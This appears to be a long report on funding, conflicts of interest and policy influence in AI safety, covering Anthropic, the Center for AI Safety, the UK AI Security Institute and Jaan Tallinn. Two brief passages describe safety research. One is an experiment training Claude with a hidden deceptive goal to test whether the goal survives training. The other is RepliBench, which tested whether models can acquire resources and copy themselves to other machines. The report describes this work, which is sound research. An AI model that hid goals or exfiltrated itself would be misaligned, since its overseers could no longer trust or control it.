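The February policy recommends that large AI companies ask independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires these bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer gives METR and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute as examples of nonprofits that might do this. But in a LessWrong post, Karnofsky described many of Anthropic's staff as "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and warned that they could become major donors to potential reviewers.

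A nonprofit can have a financial stake in Anthropic's share price without owning any shares. Suppose employees promise 25,000 shares to a nonprofit that reviews the company, and Anthropic adds three for each one. The nonprofit now expects 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the listing price, and three-quarters of them come from the company it is supposed to check. If it publishes a finding that knocks 10% off the share price before the gift arrives, the gift will be worth $830,000 less. By TechCrunch's estimates, Anthropic would supply about 70% of all the money from staff gifts and company matching.

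Critics expect the pressure to come mostly from which groups donors choose to fund. One commenter on the EA Forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suit their interests. According to Transformer, groups that campaign for a halt, such as PauseAI and MIRI, are unlikely to receive much. Even if nobody threatens reviewers, a nonprofit that criticises politely and recommends another test might grow faster than one that recommends stopping.

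The effect may be weaker than critics fear. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so a reviewer could offend many of them and still have donors left. Some employees joined because they feared what AI might do, and they may want harsh reviewers. The alternatives also have drawbacks. A reviewer paid directly by Anthropic would depend on it even more, and Moskovitz and Tuna already supply most of the field's philanthropic money. A few thousand new donors might make nonprofits less dependent on that couple but more dependent on Anthropic.

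The policy's ban on financial interests would apply to reviewers that own shares, but it may not cover gifts from shareholders. Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient Giving, has urged organisations to prepare for closer press attention by investing in "high-integrity conduct". Under Coefficient's own rule, shares from its AI investments go to a malaria charity by default, which removes one motive to protect AI companies. Reviewers could go further and refuse gifts from the staff of any company they examine, but they would lose some of their most likely donors. A common fund could sell donated shares at once and hide the donors' names from reviewers. That would protect a reviewer's budget from changes in the share price, but everyone would still know which company's success had funded most of it.

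### Whether careful founders sped up the race

According to the Economist editorial in Hindustan Times, effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood AI's dangers should control it. The Economist faults them for adding competition that probably sped up AI's development.

The history gives this argument some support, because people worried about an existing laboratory have twice started another one. Musk and Altman started OpenAI largely because they did not trust Google with AGI, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first.

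Competition makes caution more expensive. A company that delays an AI model for six months of extra tests loses six months of sales. If it has a rival, it also loses some customers, and investors and researchers may follow them. Anthropic's recent results fit this pattern. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considers slow by its standards. He thinks Anthropic had fallen behind OpenAI and others in the practical quality of its models, and expects its newer model, Opus 5.5, to help it catch up.

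Anthropic's plans have become more ambitious too. In 2023 it told potential investors that it wanted up to $5 billion for models that might "begin to automate large portions of the economy". According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan in the prospectus is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims its business will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Yudkowsky's early warnings were about this same self-improvement.

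It is much harder to say how much faster AI has advanced as a result. OpenAI and Google were already competing when Anthropic began, and a third competitor usually changes a race less than a second one does. The founders' departure also took senior researchers away from OpenAI and may have slowed it for a time. The Economist's "probably" is a judgement, and its editorial does not estimate how many months anyone gained.

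The early investors are probably less responsible than the founders. Several of the founders had held senior posts at OpenAI, and within about two years Google was willing to invest in their company. They might well have raised the first few hundred million dollars elsewhere. If so, Tallinn did little to speed up AI, and little to make it safer unless he changed what the company did with the money. He defends such investments by saying that he displaces money from people who don't care, which also assumes that the company would have found the money elsewhere.

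Anthropic's main defence is that people need advanced models in order to study their dangers. Kaplan told Vox in 2023 that safety research is "very, very bottlenecked" by the lack of experiments on such models. For example, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, was planning to train a version of its model Claude to deceive people. It would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then train it on human preferences in the usual way and see whether the hidden goal survived. Kaplan thought ordinary training might remove a simple deception because the deception was inefficient. Hubinger replied that if the deception did not last, it might only mean that the team had not tried hard enough to produce it.

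The experiment needed a capable model, but the people running it did not have to work for the company that built it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, studies similar problems, though outside groups like it depend on AI companies for access to models. Anthropic has its own models, but to fund its laboratory it must find customers for ever more powerful ones. Vox conceded that the company's need to raise billions for the sake of safety could look "more than a little self-serving".

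Anthropic's defenders can also argue that someone else would have taken its place at the frontier, and that a careful company there can adopt safeguards for others to copy. Legg made a similar case for joining the race in 2008. This argument is strongest if the careful company behaves differently from its rivals when caution puts it at a disadvantage. The evidence that Anthropic would do so is mixed. It says it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its competitors do, but it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. It warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Yet thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thinks the company plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety, to sound more like a normal business. Investors who bought shares on that understanding may object if Anthropic gives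 up a large profit to avoid a danger, but with 49.9% of the general vote they could not overrule the founders.

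## The Center for AI Safety and its director's work for xAI and Scale AI

Dan Hendrycks has advised Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the data company Scale AI while running a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. An outside adviser has less formal power over an AI company than a small shareholder does. The Center's lobbying arm co-sponsored a California AI bill, and critics accused Hendrycks of standing to profit from the bill.

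Hendrycks founded the Center in San Francisco after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. His technical work includes MMLU, a widely used test of language models.

### Who pays for the Center

The Center does research, brings new people into the field and campaigns on the danger of extinction. FTX gave it at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Open Philanthropy gave the next large sums, according to its *Center for AI Safety* (2022) and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023). Jaan Tallinn has been an important donor since late 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants list gives the amounts. His figures below include money for the Center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

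| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FTX | 2022 | at least $6.5 million |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $5.16 million |
| Open Philanthropy | February 2023 | $1.43 million |
| Open Philanthropy | April 2023 | $4.03 million |
| Open Philanthropy | October 2023 | $1.87 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | second half of 2023 | $1.33 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $5.07 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $1.06 million |

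The February 2023 grant funded a workshop, competition prizes and a fellowship that paid philosophers to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's other grants to the center were for general support.

VentureBeat reported in July 2023 that over 90% of the Center's funding came through Open Philanthropy. That figure probably leaves out FTX's money. Based on the grants above, Open Philanthropy had awarded $10.6 million by then, which is at most 62% of the total when FTX's money is included.

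In October 2023 the FTX estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena to learn what FTX had paid the Center and under what contracts. It was not seeking repayment at that point. That month Open Philanthropy (2023) made what it called an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of the Center's running costs. It gave no reason for ending its support. In a review of its work that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Open Philanthropy still cited the Center's headlines as a sign that its own early support for AI safety had raised awareness of the risks.

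The Center survived the loss of its main funder. Tallinn's recommended grants for 2024 were more than two and a half times the exit grant, so Open Philanthropy had less influence over the Center than its share of the early money suggests. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, contributed to many of the fund's awards in 2026, but not to the Center's. Tallinn's support fell to less than $500,000 that year.

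### Hendrycks and effective altruism

Hendrycks told the Boston Globe that he was never an adherent of effective altruism, although he had some contact with it. VentureBeat, which quotes the interview, also reports his view that AI safety "can, and does, stand apart from effective altruism". It adds that he says he became interested in AI safety through 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers project.

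The director can describe his own beliefs accurately and still owe the movement much, including his interest in AI safety. The Center's early money came mostly from donors close to the movement. But accepting a grant doesn't commit anyone to the donor's philosophy, and a person can fear an AI catastrophe without holding any view about how to give to charity. He has also had support from elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* lists him as a 2023 fellow of its AI programme.

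### One sentence on extinction

In May 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of academics and other people in the industry. TIME counted more than 500 signatories in all. VentureBeat credits Musk with a key part in persuading AI leaders to sign.

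Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute had asked laboratories to pause, and no major laboratory did. The Center's sentence included no specific request, so people who wanted a ban and people about to train a larger model could both sign it. This is probably why the company heads signed. In doing so they acknowledged publicly that their own industry might kill everyone, but they did not promise to do anything differently.

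Several researchers thought the statement did harm by taking attention from other problems. Kyunghyun Cho, who studies AI at New York University, told VentureBeat that such talk was "sucking the air out of the room". Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology objected that people often report existential threats as fact, and that repetition makes every lesser harm seem unimportant. Both objections are about how the public divides its attention, and neither shows that the risk is small. The statement is open to them because it calls for treating extinction from AI as a global priority and mentions no other harm from AI.

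### The job at xAI

In 2021, while still a doctoral student, Hendrycks predicted on an online forum that Musk would return to building advanced AI in 2023. When reports of a new company appeared in spring 2023, the Center's newsletter, which he edits, carried a warning that another competitor would probably leave every developer with less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee of the new company, to ask how it would approach safety. The exchange turned into a recruitment process, and he became xAI's safety adviser when Musk launched the company in July 2023. He told TIME that his graduate research had helped him get the post and that he met Musk only late in the interviews.

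xAI pays him $1 a year, and he holds no shares in it. He said he had chosen these terms to avoid conflicts of interest. He kept his job at the Center.

When he joined xAI, Hendrycks still called competitive pressure the largest risk factor. He raised it at his first meeting with Musk, who he said "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". Hendrycks expected Musk's wealth to make xAI a leading company whether or not he advised it, and he preferred to be the adviser. He looked to governments to deal with the race itself, and worried more about armies than companies. He estimated an 80% chance that an international AI arms race would end in a catastrophe killing all or most of humanity.

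Shane Legg and Tallinn had defended their own involvement in AI companies in much the same way. The argument is easier to accept from Hendrycks, because he brought xAI no capital and did not stand to profit from it. But he did bring it credibility, since naming the head of a well-known safety group as an adviser makes a company look more careful, whether or not it takes his advice.

### The job at Scale AI

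Scale AI labels data that other companies use to train their models. Hendrycks also became an adviser there in November 2024, when investors valued the company at about $14 billion. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, found the new role on his LinkedIn page. Scale AI did not immediately respond to her questions, but Hendrycks told her that he had no equity and that the job paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI.

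He also said that he and Scale had spent the past year working together on research and on tests of the capabilities and safety of AI models. Because that collaboration came before the appointment, later joint work may have been a continuation of it rather than a result of the appointment.

Goldman suggested that Scale might also value Hendrycks for his closeness to Musk, who had just helped Donald Trump win the presidential election. Scale already had one link to the incoming administration through its managing director, Michael Kratsios, who had been chief technology officer in Trump's first term. Goldman reports no case in which Hendrycks lobbied for the company.

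### Which roles continue in 2026

Hendrycks was still the Center's executive director in June 2026. It is less clear whether he still advises either company, because a post that pays a few dollars and carries no shares can end without leaving much of a record. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's page on a Singapore government website, named him as xAI's adviser in April 2025, on the same terms as before. MATS's *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile, lists both companies but is undated.

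The Center's ties to the two companies have also become closer through its choice of president. It announced in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) that Kim, an early xAI employee, would lead its research and strategy. Kim had built tools for training xAI's Grok models and had earlier been an engineer at Scale. Someone who knows how companies build such systems is useful to a safety group, but the appointment also means that two people with a history at xAI now run an organisation that may want to criticise the company.

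### What SB 1047 would have done

SB 1047 was a California bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March version, which would have required developers of powerful AI models, and companies that supplied the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards and policies to prevent "critical harms". It would also have set up a publicly owned cloud computing cluster and a state body to oversee the models' development. The bill included audit requirements, which later mattered to Hendrycks.

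In *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, Quach (2024) explains that the bill's backers turned to a state because they feared a second Trump presidency would overturn federal attempts to control AI.

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by helping to develop it and campaigning for it. According to the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. The Center acted through its Action Fund. American law limits how much an ordinary charity may lobby, and Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said the Center wanted "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work". The fund received $420,000 of Tallinn's money in the second half of 2023 and $2.6 million in 2024.

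Accounts differ on how much of the bill the Center wrote. Goldman says that Hendrycks played a big role in drafting it. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, claims that he and the Center wrote it "in all but name". But Calvin also said that the Action Fund exists partly because Wiener had contacted the Center. If Wiener sought out the Center, he was already interested in AI safety and would probably have written some bill on it without Hendrycks. The Center is more likely to have influenced what the bill required.

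By June the state Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) begins its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies, who wrote that losing control of AI could result in human extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li were among those who thought the bill could stifle innovation. The Assembly also passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

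Newsom then set up a working group on advanced AI models, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Wiener followed with SB 53, which wrote into law the safety testing that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily promised.

### The Gray Swan dispute

Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing the security of AI systems, launched publicly in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. Hendrycks was a co-founder and shareholder. Gorrell (2024) argued in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill* that if the law required AI developers to undergo audits, they would need the kind of evidence that Gray Swan's tools seemed able to provide, and Hendrycks would profit from a requirement he had helped create.

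Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July, within about a week. It said that it took no position on the bill, would not design products to meet the audit requirements, and would never be a compliance auditor. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

The company's answer was weaker than its adviser's, because a promise about future products is easy to drop and a strict safety law might bring customers to a testing company even if it never did a formal audit. Hendrycks had a conflict of interest while he held shares, whatever his motives were. Astral Codex Ten, which is sympathetic to him, puts the equity at around $20 million. If that is right, a law that raised Gray Swan's value by only 5% would have added $1 million to the value of his shares.

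There is little reason to think that Hendrycks backed the bill for the money. He had been warning about AI for years, and he gave up his shares in July, while the bill still had a good chance of passing. But this came too late for the senators, who had voted before Gray Swan's public launch, and it is not clear whether Wiener or anyone else in the legislature knew of Hendrycks's stake by then.

### Four questions about an adviser

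People who argue about Hendrycks tend to run together his pay, his shares, the disclosure of his roles and the effect of his advice. The answers differ from one company to the next:

| Role | Pay | Shares | Disclosure | Did the company act on his advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, from July 2023 | $1 a year | none | public from the start | Musk agreed with him about racing; no known change in plans |
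| Scale AI, from 2024 | $12 a year | none | on LinkedIn | joint research, which began before the role |
| Gray Swan, until July 2024 | not known | perhaps $20 million | public by the launch | not known |
| Gray Swan, afterwards | none | none | announced by the company | not known |

Shares create a greater conflict of interest than pay. An adviser on an ordinary salary loses it if he offends the company, but a shareholder gains from anything that makes the company more valuable, including a law. Hendrycks could therefore be paid almost nothing in any of his roles and still have had a serious conflict. Giving up both pay and shares doesn't make an adviser disinterested, because he may still enjoy access to powerful people or hope that it will benefit his nonprofit, and no financial rule covers that.

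People can allow for a possible bias only if it is disclosed before they decide. Hendrycks's position at xAI was public months before the Senate Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047 in April 2024, so anyone who suspected him of favouring Musk could say so in time. His Gray Swan shares became a public issue only after the Senate vote.

Hendrycks's integrity doesn't show whether companies follow his advice. Astral Codex Ten reports that he has a reputation for being incorruptible, and his handling of the Gray Swan shares supports it, but a company can ignore an honest adviser, and that may be easier if it pays him $1 a year and gives him no vote. His appointment was a sign of what xAI wanted people to think it cared about, though VentureBeat took it as the clearest sign yet that leading laboratories were bringing ideas about existential risk to the public. Showing that he changed the company would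 require an example of a model that it delayed or a test that it added because of him, and neither TIME nor Goldman describes one. A written safety policy would be weak evidence, since four of xAI's competitors had promised safety testing without his help. Hendrycks said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that xAI was still too new for him to be specific about the job.

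## Advisers to the British government, the European Union and the United Nations

The Center for AI Safety also worked with the British government. In June 2023 ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a new government AI research team. The team grew into the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful AI models before companies release them. Jaan Tallinn, who funds much AI safety work, served on a European Commission expert group from 2018 and on a UN advisory body in 2023 and 2024.

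### The taskforce and its people

That spring, before he got the job, Hogarth wrote an article in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like" AI. Once appointed, he asked AI specialists and safety researchers anywhere in the world to get in touch, and said he had £100 million to spend. Someone with no connection to him copied the appeal to the EA Forum under the title *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest* and added that he seemed to take existential risk seriously. Effective altruists therefore heard about the jobs early, but so did Hogarth's Twitter followers.

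In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven advisers, chosen to connect AI research with national security. Three worked in national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Helen Stokes-Lampard was a family doctor, and Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, was a start-up investor who was also preparing the government's AI summit. The other two, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers. Bengio had won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Open Philanthropy had given a grant to his institute in Montreal. Christiano, who later joined the US government, had the closest ties to effective altruism of the seven.

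The movement was better represented among the taskforce's staff and partners. Some of its researchers had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at three research groups that Open Philanthropy had funded: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy had also supported David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped plan the taskforce's work. It recommended $250,000 for his research and another $140,050 for a charity to collaborate with him.

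Four of the taskforce's first six partner organisations came from the same circles: Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, RAND and ARC Evals, which tested whether AI systems could copy themselves and survive without human help. Christiano, one of the taskforce's advisers, had an interest in ARC Evals because he had co-founded the research centre it belonged to. The taskforce's report listed him as an adviser and ARC Evals as a partner, but did not disclose the connection. The other two partners were the security firm Trail of Bits and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology.

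This pattern arose because, in 2023, most people who knew how to test the most advanced AI models worked either for the companies or for nonprofits that Open Philanthropy supported. When Hogarth arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed only one researcher with experience of such AI. Hogarth wanted outsiders to test the models so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". Because Open Philanthropy had spent years paying for the careers of the people ministers would want to hire, it did not need to lobby them. This is probably the clearest effect its money had on British policy.

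### Hogarth's shares

Hogarth had invested in companies that his team would examine. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera as the holdings directly within the taskforce's scope. He sold all of these holdings except Stability AI, from which he arranged to receive no personal gain. He also sold his stake in Faculty, though the department had not considered it a conflict.

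Under an unusual rule set by the department, Hogarth could receive only what the shares had been worth in June 2023, when he became chair. He therefore could not profit from anything the taskforce did before the sale. He also gave up all later gains, which for Anthropic have been enormous.

The government explained this less well to Parliament. When it appointed Hogarth, it said in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the measures would apply from the start of his role. In September a House of Lords committee asked for details. Munby (2023), the department's most senior official, replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed an agreement that was too commercially sensitive to publish. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" the measures, which suggests that some were unfinished four months after he started and two weeks before the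 summit.

Hogarth remained a partner in Plural, a venture capital firm, and promised to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. The rules dealt well with his financial interests but did not cover his opinions. Nobody expected them to, since ministers probably chose him partly for those opinions.

### Who set the agenda at Bletchley

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, put two representatives, Clifford and the official Jonathan Black, in charge of the preparations. They consulted other governments and the leading AI companies, while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met civil society groups.

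The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the summit to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best existing ones. It focused on the risks of misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and of losing control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and national policies.

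Loss of control had been the central concern of Yudkowsky and Bostrom for two decades, so their ideas had clearly reached the British government. Sunak's speech the week before the summit shows one route. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) reported that the prime minister spoke of people losing control of a superintelligence and of possible "extinction". He quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from that May, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet.

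In July 2023 four AI companies launched an industry body that defined "frontier" models as those exceeding the abilities of the best existing ones. The taskforce added "Frontier" to its name in September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected that the term left out every model already on sale. The government's definition partly meets his objection, because it covered models that "match or exceed" the best available, but the companies still had good reason to favour a summit about future products.

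Clifford was the only one of the taskforce's advisers with an official role in planning the agenda. Christiano and Bengio commented on the government's discussion paper for the summit, but so did Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts many claims about existential risk. The UK government's *Frontier AI* says the paper does not represent its reviewers' views. Ministers could have ignored all of these people. Sunak seems to have wanted a strong statement himself. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, report that he was pressing other countries to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm".

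### The criticism and the declaration's text

More than 100 trade unions and civil society groups signed an open letter to Sunak just before the summit. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) quotes their complaint that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. The signatories said AI was already harming millions of people and that the communities and workers it affected most had been left out. According to Computer Weekly, the signatories included Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had chaired a government advisory board on data ethics.

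Some of those invited agreed. According to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, 11 organisations at the summit, about a tenth of the participants, objected after its declaration came out that it overlooked discrimination, exploitation and lost jobs.

The text supports only part of this criticism. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, never uses the words "extinction" or "existential". It uses "catastrophic" once, in the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Before discussing frontier AI, it lists human rights, fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias, among other issues, and calls them all "critically important". This is its longest list of specific problems, and it concerns harms that AI can already do.

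But the signatories promised to do very little about present harms beyond welcoming the efforts of other international bodies. The declaration ends with a two-part agenda for frontier AI, which is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies based on it. Most of the work that followed dealt with misuse and loss of control, although concern about extinction had not pushed present harms out of the text.

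The discussions were more balanced than the letter or Sunak's speech suggested. Of four roundtables on risk, one dealt with loss of control and one with elections, bias, crime and inequality. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises their chairs' reports. The group on loss of control thought that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human oversight. But it could not rule this out, and suggested that a pause in some development might be suitable. The group on society was more alarmed about current AI, concluding that it was already "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

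The critics have a stronger case about who attended. The event had space for only about 100 people, and some of the places went to the companies whose products were under discussion. A union whose members were losing work to software had reason to feel excluded, even though the declaration mentioned fairness.

### From safety to security

Sunak announced before the summit that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". She told the Lords committee that it would not be a regulator. It could test a model and warn ministers but could not stop a company from releasing one. Companies gave it early access to their models voluntarily.

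The new institute was meant to study more than catastrophes. Donelan suggested that it might develop ways to check training data for bias. It recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI, and Jade Leung from OpenAI, according to techUK (2024). Leung had earlier worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute.

In February 2025 a Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that the new name better described the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

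In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, Meyer (2025) interpreted the change as a retreat from AI safety. Hogarth, still the chair, said that the institute had focused on security from the start. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, expressed the organisation's disappointment that Britain appeared to be turning from safety towards national security.

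Those who had wanted the institute to study bias and discrimination lost the most from the change. Catastrophic risk stayed within its scope, partly because ministers could describe biological weapons and cyber attacks as national security matters. Loss of control is harder to describe that way, but ministers still raised it in their statement to Parliament about the new name, citing an international report led by Bengio on what might happen if people were not directing AI systems (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

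On the day it announced the new name, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The register of Hogarth's interests, updated ten days later, shows that he had already sold his shares in the company.

DSIT planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. At recent exchange rates, the first figure is roughly a fifth of what Coefficient Giving donated to AI safety in 2025. This public funding makes the institute one of very few organisations doing such work that do not depend on the field's donors.

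The AI Security Institute's staff still have ties to these groups. In 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, was one of three research directors, and Leung was chief technology officer. Irving now leads Resolution, whose grant from Coefficient is about twice the institute's yearly budget. *AI Security Institute*, a wiki article from early 2026, lists Leung as both chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ. Leung probably has more influence in British government than anyone else with this background, because she helps run the institute that produces the evidence and also advises the prime minister, who acts on it.

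### What the institute has tested

A government worried only about spies and terrorists would still have funded much of the institute's work. In December 2025, for example, the institute reported that AI systems were helping untrained people succeed at laboratory tasks they could not do before, which the intelligence services would want to know whatever they thought about superintelligence.

Other projects are harder to explain without the founders' influence. *RepliBench* (2025), by the institute's researchers, tested whether AI systems could obtain money and computing power, copy their own files to another machine, and keep running there. It found that the best models could do many of the separate steps but were not yet a credible threat. The question follows from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's argument that a capable machine would try to avoid being switched off, and ARC Evals had worked on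 it before the taskforce existed. Hogarth's taskforce also formed partnerships to study deceptive behaviour, which his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, lists beside biosecurity and cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute says that, as well as testing models before their release, it has put more than £15 million into research grants.

The founders' concerns are visible in what the institute measures, but harder to find in how the government uses the results. The institute can only publish or advise, and Britain still had no law on frontier AI by the autumn of 2026.

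### Tallinn in Brussels

The European Commission appointed 52 people, including Tallinn, to its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The members came from companies, universities, trade unions and consumer groups. The group produced *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019 and 33 policy and investment recommendations two months later. The guidelines set seven requirements for AI systems, including human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency and fairness.

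In a short passage near the end, the group wrote that long-term concerns deserved regular assessment because their impact could be so high. In a footnote, it gave AGI and superintelligence as examples and added that many people thought them unrealistic. Tallinn may have argued for this passage, but Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, also had such worries and had written about the danger of creating machines that could suffer.

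Tallinn's single seat gave him little power to set the group's priorities. Even Metzinger, whose job was to help draft a list of "red lines" (uses of AI that Europe should never allow), could not keep it in the published guidelines. He complained in 2019 that industry members had objected to the term and that the guidelines contained only "critical concerns".

The Bletchley Declaration had a more direct effect on European law. Its signatories warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, in a list of the dangers that the most powerful models could pose. It is too long and awkward for two groups of officials to have written independently. Recitals explain a law without imposing duties, but the Act does require the makers of such models to assess and reduce these dangers.

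### Tallinn at the United Nations

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed 39 people to a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Tallinn again received a seat. Other members included Mira Murati of OpenAI and two people who chaired roundtables at Bletchley, Marietje Schaake and Yi Zeng. James Manyika of Google was one of the two co-chairs, a more powerful position than anyone from an existential risk group held.

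Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments, a fund to help poorer countries, and a small AI office within the UN. The report is mostly about who will benefit from AI and which countries have a say in governing it, not about extinction. The members discussed an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, somewhat like the one for nuclear energy. They did not recommend creating it yet, but thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious. Tallinn's published priorities, such as speed limits for AI, go much further.

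The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025. It has 40 members, about as many as the advisory body, but a narrower job. It summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects once a year, and may not tell governments what policies to adopt. Tallinn is not a member, but Bengio, who has a scientific reputation that Tallinn lacks, is. Bengio led the international safety report, but on the panel he is only one of 40 members.

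## Washington think tanks, fellowships and the first US safety institute

In 2023 British ministers hired specialists whose careers Open Philanthropy had helped fund. The grantmaker had been developing a similar pool of specialists in Washington since 2019. It funded a think tank at Georgetown University, fellowships in Congress and federal agencies, and research at RAND, a policy institute that has advised the government for decades. Jason Matheny was the think tank's first director, sat on the fellowship programme's board, and became head of RAND in 2022.

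### Matheny's advice to effective altruists

In 2017 Matheny ran IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. In a talk that June, he urged effective altruists to take government jobs (Matheny, 2017). He had meant to become an architect until he read a World Bank report comparing how cheaply different health programmes saved lives. He then worked on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. After scientists built a virus from scratch in 2002, he turned to the danger of engineered diseases, which brought him to the Future of Humanity Institute. He decided that people like Nick Bostrom were better at the research than he was, and that he could do more good by getting them government money.

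He told his audience that even fairly junior officials have great influence over budgets, and he valued a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision at $1 billion in expectation. This overstates the good an official does, because she only changes how the government spends money it would have spent anyway. If her advice makes the spending 5% more useful, the expected gain is $50 million, and if her advice makes it less useful, the result is an expected loss. Still, $50 million is far more than most people could ever donate.

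Matheny also recommended working for a few years as a contractor or at a think tank. He pointed out that the Heritage Foundation had a good deal of influence on the first Trump administration, and that Brookings and other think tanks had influenced earlier ones. He suggested finding people with enviable jobs and copying their career steps. He also asked anyone interested in national security to contact him, because he needed help.

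In 2025 an anonymous former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had called on effective altruists to "infiltrate" the government and had been placing people who shared his fears about AI ever since. Matheny did not use that word in the talk, which the movement's own website published. RAND replied that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service. That reply was incomplete, because the talk specifically asked effective altruists to apply.

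### A think tank at Georgetown

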